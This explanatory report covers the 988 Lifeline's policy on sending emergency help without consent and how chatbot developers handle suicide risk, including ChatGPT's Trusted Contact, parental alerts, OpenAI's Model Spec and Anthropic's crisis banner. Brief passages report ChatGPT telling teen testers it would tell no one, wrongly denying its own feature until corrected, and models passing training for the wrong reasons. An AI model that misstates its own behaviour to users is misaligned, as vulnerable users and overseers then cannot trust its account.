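988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) sets the current rule, and a supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, defines the terms. Counselors must ask everyone who makes contact whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. The guide recommends asking within about five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a chat or text conversation.

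Anyone who reports suicidal thoughts gets a fuller assessment of desire, intent, capability and buffers. Desire covers the wish to die and the feelings behind it, such as hopelessness. Intent covers a plan, preparations or a stated intention to die. Capability includes past attempts, intoxication and access to means. Buffers are protective factors, such as social support, reasons for living or a good connection with the counselor.

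*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) explains how counselors weigh these factors without adding them up into a score. Suicidal desire is fairly common and does not signal imminent risk by itself. If the person also has either intent or capability, the counselor's judgment may depend on buffers. If desire, intent and capability are all present, buffers may make no difference. The counselor also has to judge whether the danger is immediate.

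Once a counselor decides that the risk is imminent, the policy sets an order:

1. Try to get the person to take part in keeping themselves safe.
2. Use the least invasive option that would work, such as a safety plan, a friend who can stay with them, or a mobile crisis team, which brings mental health workers to the person.
3. If only emergency services would be enough, ask the person to agree to them.
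4. Send emergency services without agreement only if the person remains unable or unwilling to secure their own safety, or if an attempt is already in progress.

Under the fourth step, a counselor may ask for help to be sent only after trying everything else, and must ask if they still believe the person is about to attempt suicide. The center must then check whether responders reached the person, and a supervisor reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours.

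### Why the Lifeline wrote the policy, and what it changed in 2022

The Lifeline wrote the policy because counselors had often done too little on the most dangerous calls. In the 2007 monitoring study by Mishara and colleagues, a suicide attempt was in progress on 33 calls, and the observers knew of emergency services being sent on only six. Eight other callers changed their minds, which left 19 calls with no sign that the danger had eased. Counselors took no steps toward a rescue on ten of the 33 calls, according to *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper from Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the Lifeline.

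In a sample of 42,242 calls from 2007, one center sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Some of that gap may reflect who was calling, but the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline concluded that centers were defining or handling imminent risk differently. Its committees approved a common rule in 2008 and published it with the supporting research in *Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010).

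988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022), the revision announced in December 2022, kept dispatch without consent but added safeguards. Centers must now look for local alternatives to emergency services, such as mobile crisis teams, and try to make formal agreements with them. Supervisors must review every dispatch, which the original policy only recommended. The original policy also exempted attempts in progress from the last-resort rule and required staff to get medical care to the person as soon as possible. Under the new definition, a person may have taken some action and still be open to help, and counselors are expected to work on immediate safety first.

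The Lifeline also dropped the term "active rescue" for sending help without consent. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, that "in a functional way, it is not that different". The central rule is indeed much the same in both versions. The safeguards could still matter, but it is unclear whether they have changed how often counselors send help without consent. Stohlmann-Rainey also pointed out that a frightened counselor with 40 calls waiting may turn to 911 sooner than the policy intends.

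### What counselors reported on 491 calls

Gould and colleagues studied how counselors applied the original policy. Between February and September 2012, counselors at eight centers filled in a four-page form after each call on which they judged the caller to be at imminent risk. The 132 counselors described 491 calls.

On 76.4% of these calls, the caller cooperated with at least one step to stay safe, most often by agreeing to do something that would reduce the danger right away, such as working on a safety plan. Counselors sent emergency services with the caller's agreement on 19.1% of calls and without it on 24.6%. On 39.1%, they judged that the risk had fallen enough during the call to make a rescue unnecessary. These figures overlap because some callers agreed to one step and refused another.

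Counselors sent emergency services on 76.8% of the 99 calls in which an attempt was in progress. A study by Gould's group from before the policy found a rate of 37.9%. Counselors seem to have become much more ready to act, which was one aim of the policy, but two studies so far apart cannot show that the policy caused the change.

Volunteers intervened without consent on 42.7% of imminent-risk calls and paid staff on 23.7%. But volunteers answered calls for an average of 6.6 hours a week and paid staff for 28.5, so the researchers could not tell whether the difference came from practice or from something else about volunteers. Counselors with more practice may be better at finding alternatives to a rescue, or they may have become too comfortable with danger. Gould and colleagues lean toward the first explanation, because nearly all the callers who were judged not to need a rescue had agreed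 to some other step.

Counselors often knew least about the callers in the greatest danger, so they often had to make the most intrusive decision with little information. On the 53 calls that the researchers classed as highest risk, counselors mostly answered "don't know" to the form's questions about hopelessness, loneliness and other signs of suicidal desire. These callers also engaged least with the counselor. Across the whole sample, counselors intervened without consent on 53.7% of calls with low engagement and 18.2% of calls with high engagement. The policy partly explains this gap, because intervention without consent is meant as a last step for callers who refuse every offer of help, and those callers are also poorly engaged.

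All of these results come from counselors' reports on their own calls. The same counselor judged the danger, chose the response and reported whether the risk had fallen. The study's best-supported finding is that counselors said they were following the policy. Nobody contacted the callers afterward, so the study can't show whether unwanted visits made people safer, or whether those whose risk seemed to fall were still safe the next day.

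### Why the rate can be 1% or 25%

In public statements to worried callers, the Lifeline has long said that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services. Drapeau's white paper gave the first detailed breakdown. It covers calls from 2019 to 2023, mostly before the 988 number started, at centers that reported data on imminent risk. Some of these were national backup centers, which reported separately.

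| Calls | Number of calls | Help sent without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent-risk calls in the 2012 study by Gould and colleagues | 491 | 24.6% |
| Imminent-risk calls at reporting centers | 66,209 | 24.8% |
| All calls answered at the same centers | 1,968,317 | 0.8% |
| Imminent-risk calls at national backup centers | 37,924 | 19.2% |
| All calls answered at the backup centers | 1,155,584 | 0.6% |

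Counselors sent help without consent in 16,402 cases, which is 24.8% of callers at imminent risk and 0.8% of all callers. The two rates differ because only about 3.4% of callers were at imminent risk. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* rounded the overall rate to 1%. In another 5,578 cases, responders could not find the person, and the records do not show whether the person had consented. If none of them had, the overall rate would be 1.1%.

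The data are rough. Reporting was largely voluntary, and by late 2023 only 20 of the regular centers were still taking part. Centers also counted dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately, so some of the 16,402 dispatches may not belong to the 66,209 imminent-risk calls. In 2024, SAMHSA, the federal agency that funds the Lifeline, planned to have states report how many contacts led to police being sent. But Drapeau's paper still seems to have the latest national breakdown by consent.

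The Lifeline's description of consent is also somewhat generous. 988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters* states that over half of dispatches are made with the caller's consent. In the white paper's main sample, the share is barely over half if we exclude people whom responders could not find, and 43% if we include them.

Critics give much higher figures. Mad in America used a 2022 survey of state agencies to calculate that 7.8% of contacts led to a response by police or emergency medical services. It added three averages: 3.6% for police, 1.9% for medical services and 2.3% for calls transferred to 911. Each average came from a different group of states, about half the calls went to centers outside the 988 network or with mixed lines, and the survey did not separate visits made with consent from those made without it. A few states also pulled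 the averages up, since the median for police was 2.0%. The 7.8% is therefore a poor estimate of the Lifeline's rate, but the survey does show how much practice may differ by state, with one state reporting police visits on 17.3% of calls.

The Koko bot reassures users about crisis lines with a figure of fewer than 1%, which is roughly right for the Lifeline if it refers to visits without consent, averaged over all callers. But the figure could seriously mislead someone who is about to tell a counselor that they have a plan and intend to act on it tonight. It would be more honest to tell users that most calls end without a visit, but that counselors may send help without consent if they believe someone's life is in immediate danger.

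### The case against, and the Lifeline's reply

*The Problem With 988*, a 2024 Trans Lifeline report by Leigh, Latty and colleagues, makes the fullest case against the policy. Trans Lifeline is a hotline that does not send emergency services without consent. The report draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who have been through mental health crises, as well as on policy documents and earlier research.

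One argument against sending emergency services without consent is that it deters people from seeking help or speaking openly. Some participants avoided hotlines because of the possible consequences, while others called but held back what they were feeling. One described the questions about suicide as a "gate" to pass before getting help. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults that Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring the police and 40% that they would be forced to go to a hospital. But the poll doesn't show how many people in crisis decided not to call because of these concerns.

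Leigh and colleagues also argue that the visits themselves do harm. Participants described police violence, forced medication, and physical and sexual assault, as well as lost jobs and stronger suicidal thoughts afterward. Beyond this sample, *911 Fails People in Mental Health Crises* (Herman and Gorenstein, 2026) reports that 911 calls about mental health are the most likely to involve police use of force.

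Hospitalization can be harmful even when police aren't violent. One woman told Mad in America she had called 988 for help with flashbacks and was not suicidal. The counselor said police would come to her home unless she drove to a psychiatric facility. She drove there, spent four days in a psychiatric hospital, and said she was suicidal by the time she left. The crisis center might well have recorded her as cooperating, so official figures on consent probably miss some coercion.

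We can't tell from the report's survey how common such experiences are, because its participants were not a representative sample of 988 callers. Trans Lifeline also takes a side in the dispute, as does Vibrant. But the accounts are enough to show that serious harm happens. It is harder to show that forced hospitalization raises the risk of suicide in general, as some critics believe, because people who are hospitalized were usually at higher risk already.

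The critics also doubt that anyone can identify who needs emergency services. Leigh and colleagues cite a review of 50 years of research in which professionals predicted suicide no better than chance. This is a strong objection to predicting who will die over the coming months or years. Counselors may do better because they make a somewhat different judgment, about someone who is describing their intentions for tonight. But Drapeau acknowledges that the Lifeline's definition of imminent risk is subjective and that no study has tested whether it improves short-term predictions.

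The Lifeline accepts much of this criticism. *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (988 Lifeline, 2024) acknowledges that police visits can be dangerous and disproportionately affect some groups, and that an involuntary intervention can leave people with trauma, shame and debt, and deter them from seeking help again. It argues that people who are suicidal are usually ambivalent about dying, and that calling a suicide prevention line is itself a sign of this. Extreme distress can also keep someone from seeing alternatives, and psychosis or intoxication can impair their judgment further.

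These arguments give a good reason not to treat a refusal during a crisis as the person's settled wish, but they do not show that a police visit would serve the person better than more conversation. A caller who is ambivalent about dying may still be sure they do not want the police. The case for sending help without consent is most convincing when an attempt is in progress because, as Drapeau told CBS News, an injured person needs a medical response and a delay could be fatal. It is weaker when a counselor is trying to predict what an uninjured person will do in the next few hours.

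### No direct comparison of the two approaches

No published study seems to have compared outcomes for callers to lines that send help without consent and lines that don't. Mad in America reports that SAMHSA told Congress in April 2024 that "no research" validated the Lifeline's emergency intervention policy. BlackLine and Samaritans NYC, like Trans Lifeline, do not dispatch without consent, but their callers probably differ from the Lifeline's, so comparing the callers' suicide rates would reveal little about the effect of dispatching without consent.

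National trends can't settle the question either. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* describes a study in which suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 were about 11% lower than expected after 988 started. This is encouraging, and it counts somewhat against the view that fear of the police has made 988 harmful overall. But the service might have done better or worse without involuntary visits.

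A dispatch may save someone who called, but the main harm falls on people who never call because they fear a dispatch. Some of them may die, and they do not appear in any center's records. Emily Krebs, a suicide researcher quoted by Mad in America, accepts that ending involuntary visits may lead to some callers' deaths but thinks it would save more lives by letting people call without fear.

Small changes in unknown numbers could decide which side is right. Suppose one in every 100 of the 16,402 dispatches prevented a death, saving 164 lives. Suppose also that fear of a visit kept 200,000 people from calling, about a tenth of the number of calls those centers answered. If a call would have saved one in every 1,220 of those people, the deaths would equal the lives saved. The two rates and the 200,000 are invented, but nobody has good evidence for better numbers.

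One feasible study would compare callers whose counselors rarely send emergency services with callers whose counselors often do. Callers usually can't choose who answers, so the two groups should be similar, at least on the same shift at the same center. Researchers could follow both groups through health and death records, although anonymity would make this hard and deaths are rare. The study would still miss people who were too afraid to call.

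### What the policy assumes that a chatbot lacks

**Location.** The original policy required centers to have caller ID or another way to identify where a call came from. Even so, 988 counselors cannot see a caller's exact location. CBS News reports that in rare cases they ask a 911 dispatcher to find it. According to the glossary in Trans Lifeline's report, the phone company can then turn on a mobile phone's location services remotely. A chatbot developer may have a billing address or a rough location from the user's internet connection, but either could be wrong. The developer also lacks the local agreements that Lifeline centers make with emergency services.

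The Lifeline's own text services have a similar problem. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that in March 2026 the network still routed texts and chats by area code or zip code, though it generally routed calls by approximate location. Knowing the address is not always enough. At one New York crisis center, responders failed to see or transport nearly a third of the callers for whom the center had started a rescue.

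A crisis-line counselor can keep someone talking while working out what to do, offer another option if they refuse the first, and sometimes stay on the line until help arrives. A chatbot can also reply at once, but by the time a human reviewer reads the conversation an hour later, the user may have called a friend or the danger may have grown. If the user stops replying, the reviewer can't tell whether they are in trouble or have gone to bed, while a counselor on a call can at least ask again.

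At the Lifeline, a person decides whether to send emergency services without consent, and a supervisor must be available at all hours. Counselors take required courses and speak with the person at risk, yet they still reach different decisions. A developer could automate the questions about desire, intent and capability, but a model's answers would not amount to the judgment the policy relies on, and most of its alarms would be false.

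A developer can still adopt the earlier steps. A chatbot can ask directly whether the person has already harmed themselves, help them choose the least intrusive way to stay safe, and encourage them to call emergency services if they are injured. If the person agrees, it could connect them directly to a crisis line, where a counselor can talk with them and judge the danger. It could also alert a contact whom the user chose in advance, which is much less forceful than sending the police.

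Leigh and colleagues recommend that hotlines disclose possible interventions at the start of every conversation. A chatbot that might alert anyone should do the same, in plain language and before the user says anything that could trigger an alert. Some users may then say less about suicidal thoughts. But if they learn about an alert only after it has been sent, they may never confide in a chatbot or a crisis line again.

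## ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature

Since May 2026, ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature has let adults name someone for OpenAI to alert if they seem to be in serious danger. This is a much milder form of escalation than a police visit, because a friend or relative gets a short message and decides what to do. Users also consent to it before there is a crisis. Both are good reasons to prefer it to calling the police, but there is no published evidence on whether the alerts help anyone, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many people have signed up.

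### How an alert reaches the contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The user enters one adult's details in the settings. That person gets an invitation explaining the role, and the feature becomes active only if they accept within a week.
2. Automated systems look for conversations in which the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
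3. When the systems find one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact themselves and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think there may be a serious concern, ChatGPT notifies the contact by email, text message or in the app.

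The alert gives only the general reason for concern, includes nothing the user wrote, and asks the contact to check in. The sample wording in OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* also says that the system may have misread the conversation and that contacts are not responsible for keeping the person safe.

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask plainly about suicide, listen before trying to solve problems, and offer to call or text a crisis line together. A contact who can't reach the person should try another way or involve someone else the person trusts. If the danger seems immediate, the contact should call emergency services. An alert could still lead to a police visit, but someone who knows the person would decide whether to call.

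The trigger for an alert seems to have changed since the launch. The May announcement referred to self-harm, while the help page refers to suicide. Self-harm is the broader term, since many people who hurt themselves do not intend to die. OpenAI does not explain whether it now sends fewer alerts or only changed the wording.

### Consent given in advance

When a crisis line sends emergency services without consent, it overrides what the person wants at that moment. With Trusted Contact, users choose someone much earlier, when they can think calmly about who they would want to be told. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* recommends talking to the contact first and agreeing on what kind of check-in would be welcome, such as a phone call. A safety plan also lists people to contact, but the person has to reach out to them during the crisis.

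Users can withdraw their consent at any time by removing their contact, and the warning in the third step gives someone who doesn't want help a reason to do so immediately. OpenAI doesn't say whether an alert already under review would still go out. The contact would at least get a message about the removal, which might lead them to ask what was wrong.

OpenAI could close this gap by dropping the warning, but then people would learn of an alert only after it had gone out. The warning also gives the person a chance to reach out first, much as counselors must, under the Lifeline's policy, seek cooperation before doing anything more forceful. It also makes the system more predictable because, according to OpenAI, if ChatGPT shows no warning, no reviewer will see the conversation and the contact will not be notified. OpenAI is probably right to keep the warning, even though some people will use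 it to avoid an alert.

Consent can also go out of date. A user may have named a partner who has since left or become abusive. To replace that person, the user must remove them, invite someone else and wait for the new contact to accept, so an occasional reminder to check the name would be useful.

### Parental alerts on teen accounts

Trusted Contact grew out of the alerts that OpenAI already sent to parents. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes the current parental alerts, which differ from Trusted Contact mainly in who sets them up and what triggers them.

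| | Trusted Contact | Parental alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Adults with personal accounts | Teenagers who have linked their account to a parent's or guardian's |
| How it starts | The user invites a contact, who accepts | Parent or teen invites the other; alerts are then on by default |
| Trigger | A possible serious concern about suicide | A possible serious concern about self-harm, or a ban over violent conversations |
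| Human review before an alert | Yes | Yes |
| Access to conversations | None | None |
| Who can end it | User or contact | Parent or teen; the parent learns if the teen unlinks |

Parental alerts stop when OpenAI identifies the account holder as 18 or older. ChatGPT then can't alert anyone until the young adult sets up Trusted Contact.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, got no parental alerts from its new test accounts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the 450 prompts warranted a crisis resource, but the testers received only two alerts. One alert could reasonably cover several prompts from the same account, so this does not mean that the system caught only two of the 251 cases. But the testers continued with other sensitive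 conversations after each alert and received no further alerts.

OpenAI disputes the findings. It told Tech Times UK that linking accounts can take several hours because it has to confirm the parent's identity. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, a spokesperson said most of the tests may have ended before the controls were active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours without an alert. This doesn't fully settle the dispute, because "several hours" could be longer than three.

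More worryingly, the Youth AI Safety Institute received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Waiting for a pattern may reduce false alarms, but it would miss a teenager who reveals a suicide plan in their first conversation. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that ChatGPT told testers it would not tell anyone about their conversations. If an alert followed that assurance, a teenager would have good reason to feel deceived.

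OpenAI has not published the figures that would help resolve the dispute. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists several unknowns, including how many accounts are linked, how long alerts take to reach parents and how often alerts are missed. Trusted Contact may have the same weaknesses, but no comparable outside test of it seems to exist.

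### OpenAI's position on the police, and what other companies do

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a similar approach, though it does not repeat that statement. OpenAI notifies the police about imminent and credible threats to other people. For users at risk of self-harm, the document lists crisis resources, encouragement to seek help, parental alerts and the Trusted Contact feature, which OpenAI was about to launch.

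OpenAI has been more open to calling emergency services for teenagers than for adults. Its *Introducing parental controls* describes work on when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if a teenager's life is in imminent danger and OpenAI can't reach a parent. OpenAI describes no such backup for adults. Each user can have only one contact, who may be asleep or on a plane, and OpenAI warns users not to rely on the feature alone.

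In July 2026, Meta began alerting parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if a teenager's chats with Meta AI, its assistant, suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. Staff review every flagged chat first, and parents are alerted even when the teenager's intent is unclear. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about adults and teenagers who seem to be at imminent risk. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in the previous year. A technology company can therefore make these referrals on a large scale, but the figure doesn't measure how many of them helped.

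Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) reported in November, in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, that Google also appeared to be building parental alerts for its Gemini chatbot. The most distinctive part of OpenAI's approach is still that it lets adults choose who should hear about a crisis, which none of these features at Meta or Google does.

### Signing up before a crisis

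Trusted Contact can help only people who have set it up, and many users may not know it exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) reports that neither its reporter nor several other users had ever seen ChatGPT mention the feature. A producer created a new account and saw nothing about it during setup. When asked directly, ChatGPT suggested that the feature might belong to another app, and it acknowledged Trusted Contact only after the reporter corrected it.

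A spokesperson told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode and that OpenAI had seen "good adoption", but gave no numbers. The spokesperson said that in text chats, ChatGPT "may" suggest Trusted Contact to people who seem suicidal and very distressed. A suggestion at that point could easily come too late, because the feature does nothing until the contact accepts the invitation.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside tried the setup and found it fairly simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone very upset. Whiteside's organization runs peer support groups for people who have been suicidal. In focus groups, members said they would like to choose someone to reach out to when suicidal thoughts became overwhelming,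 and to make that choice while they were thinking clearly. This is encouraging, but people who attend a support group are already willing to tell others that they have been suicidal.

Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, raised what is probably the most serious problem, which is that people who are seriously considering suicide may be the least willing to name a contact. They often believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them, so a warning that ChatGPT might alert a friend could feel like one more way of causing trouble. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association says that feeling like a burden is also a reason people turn to chatbots. Some users therefore confide in ChatGPT because they don't want to tell the people they might name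 as a contact.

Signing up early should reduce this problem somewhat. Someone who is doing well may find it easier to ask a friend, and the friend's acceptance suggests they want to help. ChatGPT could remind the user in its warning that the friend agreed to hear from them at a time like this.

Lockman also doubts that a chatbot can replace a trained clinician in helping someone decide whom to name, though she sees the feature as another chance for human connection. Wilcox told NPR that a person who intends to die needs a human trained in assessing suicide risk, and most friends have no such training. The contact's most useful step may be to bring in someone with that training.

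### Evidence from callers, relatives and friends

Two groups in crisis-line research offer partial comparisons with Trusted Contact: people who accept help for themselves and people who seek help for someone else.

In the study of 491 imminent-risk calls that Gould and colleagues published in 2016, 76.4% of callers cooperated with at least one step to stay safe. That figure also counts steps such as working on a safety plan, so the share who agreed to involve a friend or relative was probably lower. Those callers also decided while talking to a counselor, whereas a ChatGPT user decides alone whether to add a trusted contact, perhaps months before a crisis.

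*Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2022) offers a closer comparison. It covers 172 calls from people worried about someone the counselor judged to be at imminent risk. Thirty counselors at six centers filled in a form after each call between December 2016 and October 2018. Most callers were relatives (46.5%) or friends (40.7%) of the person at risk.

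On all but one of the calls, the counselor and caller agreed on at least one step to help the person at risk. On 41.3% of calls, they found a way to help without emergency services, such as sending a mobile crisis team or having the caller stay with the person. The counselor or caller contacted emergency services on 58.1% of calls, compared with about 46% when people at imminent risk called for themselves. Gould and colleagues point out that a counselor can often reduce the danger by talking directly with the person at risk, which is not possible when someone else calls.

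Callers who knew less about the situation seem to have relied on emergency services more often. The counselor or the caller contacted them on 44.4% of the calls where the caller's information came from seeing the person face to face, and on 67.8% where it came from elsewhere, such as text messages. The rate was 66.7% when the counselor could not find out whether a suicide attempt was in progress, and 36.5% when there was no attempt. Other differences between the calls could explain some of this. For example, relatives were more likely than friends to have seen the person and may also have been better placed to help.

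OpenAI's alert gives the contact little information. This protects the user's privacy, but a contact who gets a vague warning and can't reach the user by phone may decide that emergency services are the only safe option. A developer could let users choose in advance to share a little more, such as whether they had mentioned a plan for that day.

A counselor may also help the contact find alternatives. Of the calls in which the counselor contacted emergency services, 77.8% also involved another step, such as follow-up by a mobile crisis team, compared with only 24.6% of those in which the caller did. Gould and colleagues think that callers contacted emergency services when nothing else seemed feasible. Counselors may also have seen less need to arrange anything else once callers had agreed to phone 911. Either way, it seems sensible for an alert to suggest that the contact phone a crisis line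 for advice unless the danger is immediate. The paper cites an early estimate that about a quarter of calls to the Lifeline already came from people worried about someone else.

The study cannot show whether any of these steps kept people safe. Counselors reported on their own calls, and even when they contacted emergency services themselves, they usually did not learn whether responders had found the person. When Mishara and colleagues compared four programs for relatives and friends of suicidal men, the men's suicidal thoughts and attempts declined in all four. But every group got a program, so the men might have improved without one.

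Neither the study of people who called for themselves nor the study of worried relatives and friends tests an automatic alert. The relatives and friends had noticed something wrong and decided to call, but a trusted contact may have noticed nothing and may not know what to do with the alert.

### How many alerts would be false

OpenAI does not publish error rates for its detector or its reviewers, but a calculation with assumed rates shows why the human review matters. Suppose 1,500 of a million users in one week are at risk, in line with OpenAI's 0.15% estimate. Suppose again that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, and that reviewers then keep 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones.

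| | At risk | Not at risk | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 0.15% |
| Flagged by the detector | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Kept by the reviewers | 1,215 | about 999 | 55% |

The reviewers remove most of the false alarms, so the share of correct flags rises from 12% to 55%. But they also dismiss the flags for 135 people who were at risk. The detector had already missed another 150, so no alert is sent for 285 of the 1,500 people at risk.

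The calculation assumes that a conversation the software wrongly flagged is no more likely than any other to fool a reviewer. This is probably too optimistic, because the false flags that reach reviewers include the most convincing ones, such as a realistic suicide note written for a novel. If reviewers confirmed 30% of the false flags instead of 10%, only 29% of alerts would be correct.

For every million people enrolled, reviewing the 11,335 flags at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,900 hours a week, or about 47 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its team as small, so either its detector flags far fewer people or enrollment is low. A stricter detector would need fewer reviewers but would probably miss more people at risk.

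Enrollment could matter more than either error rate. If only 5% of the million users had a trusted contact, and people at risk were no more likely than others to have one, 75 of the 1,500 would be enrolled and about 61 would trigger an alert. Perfect detection and review would raise that only to 75. Offering the feature at sign-up might therefore help more people than improving the software.

People who sign up may also be at higher risk than the average user, as the members of Whiteside's support groups presumably are. If 1% of enrolled users were at risk in a given week, the same error rates would make 89% of alerts correct. Letting people opt in could therefore make a larger share of alerts correct than the 55% figure suggests.

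Some of the people counted as "not at risk" may be having a hard time and appreciate the call. But a false alert still reveals something private, and the same users probably trigger false alerts repeatedly. The contact of someone who writes crime novels might get three mistaken alerts in a year and ignore the fourth, which could be real.

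## Crisis rules written by developers and by US states

What a chatbot writes to someone who mentions suicide depends mostly on rules set by its developer, and several developers now publish theirs. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing such documents. Developers have therefore largely decided for themselves which responses to fix and which to leave to the model. California and New York also legally require some chatbots to give one fixed response, a referral to a crisis service.

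The developer of a model often doesn't run the product people use. Another business, here called the operator, may build a companion app or tutoring service on a model it rents. Each set of rules therefore has to specify what the operator can change as well as what the user can.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. It gives every rule a level of authority. Operators and users can't override a "root" rule, but either can change a "user-level" default with an explicit instruction.

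OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) has crisis rules at both levels. The root rule forbids the model to encourage or enable self-harm. The model should also tell the person that they are not alone and that people and resources can help. If the person is in imminent danger, it should always advise them to get immediate help. This applies to hints as well as plain statements, such as a message saying that everyone would be better off if the writer went away for good.

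The rule for mental health conversations in general is a user-level default. The model should acknowledge the person's feelings and help them feel heard. It should not judge, diagnose, offer unrealistic reassurance, change the subject or end the conversation. It should provide crisis resources "when appropriate", ideally ones suited to the person's location.

On a strict reading of the rules, ChatGPT can stop repeating the hotline number if a user asks, as long as it still points to help in general terms and urges immediate help if the danger becomes imminent. This seems sensible, since repetition achieved little in the ResourceBot study. But it requires the model to judge when danger is imminent, which trained counselors find difficult.

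OpenAI illustrates the default with example replies to someone who says they might kill themselves. The good reply acknowledges the person's pain, suggests talking to someone they trust, and gives both a phone and a text service. One of the bad replies says that the model is not a therapist, advises the person to find one, and gives the hotline number. OpenAI counts this reply as a violation even though it includes the number, so a test that checks only for the number would wrongly pass it.

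Another root rule, on preventing imminent harm, limits escalation. In one example, a user is afraid of a stranger outside their home. The model should tell the user to call emergency services, and OpenAI labels a reply "overstepping" if the model says it is contacting the police itself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec covers only the model, while the whole product also includes monitoring and other layers. Readers have to look in OpenAI's other documents to learn when the company might alert someone.

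### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five core values on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed style guidance and added a section on using context, including earlier conversations and memories. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

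Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged" despite the new headings. He still classes the document as a set of rules for action, in contrast to Anthropic's constitution, which emphasizes character. He also thinks many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases.

Newsroom America reports that minimizing harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries, and users direct the model only within those boundaries. This limit matters when a user intends to die, because the model's foundation is faithfulness to human intent. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider what the user might want after more reflection and can raise this with them, but should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made.

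OpenAI illustrates this with an angry email, but the passage also fits a suicidal user quite well. The Lifeline argues that most suicidal people are ambivalent about dying. A model that followed the passage could ask about the part of the user that wants to live, without claiming to know that the user really wants help. The passage gives less support for overriding a refusal, which the Lifeline does when it sends emergency services without consent.

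These rules don't guarantee how ChatGPT will behave. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. In March, OpenAI said such gaps can arise because training lags behind the text, accidentally teaches the wrong behavior, or can't cover every rare case. OpenAI also said a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. All of these problems matter in a crisis because crisis conversations are rare and vary a great deal.

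The crisis rules in the 2025 edition cite no studies. OpenAI's evidence is mostly expert advice. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries. Psychiatrists and psychologists also helped it decide when to create the safety summaries that carry risk information into later chats, and how long the model should use them. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's extra rules for users under 18. Expert advice can catch bad ideas, but it can't show whether a response works, particularly when OpenAI's own clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of the replies they scored.

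### Anthropic's constitution and crisis banner

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the values and conduct the company wants from its model, Claude. It lists a few things Claude must never do, whatever anyone tells it, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. None of these "hard constraints" concerns suicide, so in a crisis Claude relies on its general judgment and a set of defaults.

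Operators can restrict what Claude talks about, but they can't stop it from pointing users to emergency services or basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. The reliability of this exception depends on how well Claude judges whether those signs are present.

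The most fixed part of Anthropic's approach is a banner in the Claude.ai app. *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) describes a small separate model that scans conversations and triggers the banner when it detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction centered on suicide or self-harm. The banner gives users ways to chat with someone, call a helpline or find services in their country. ThroughLine, a company that maintains a network of vetted helplines, supplies the listings. Anthropic also consults the International Association for Suicide Prevention.

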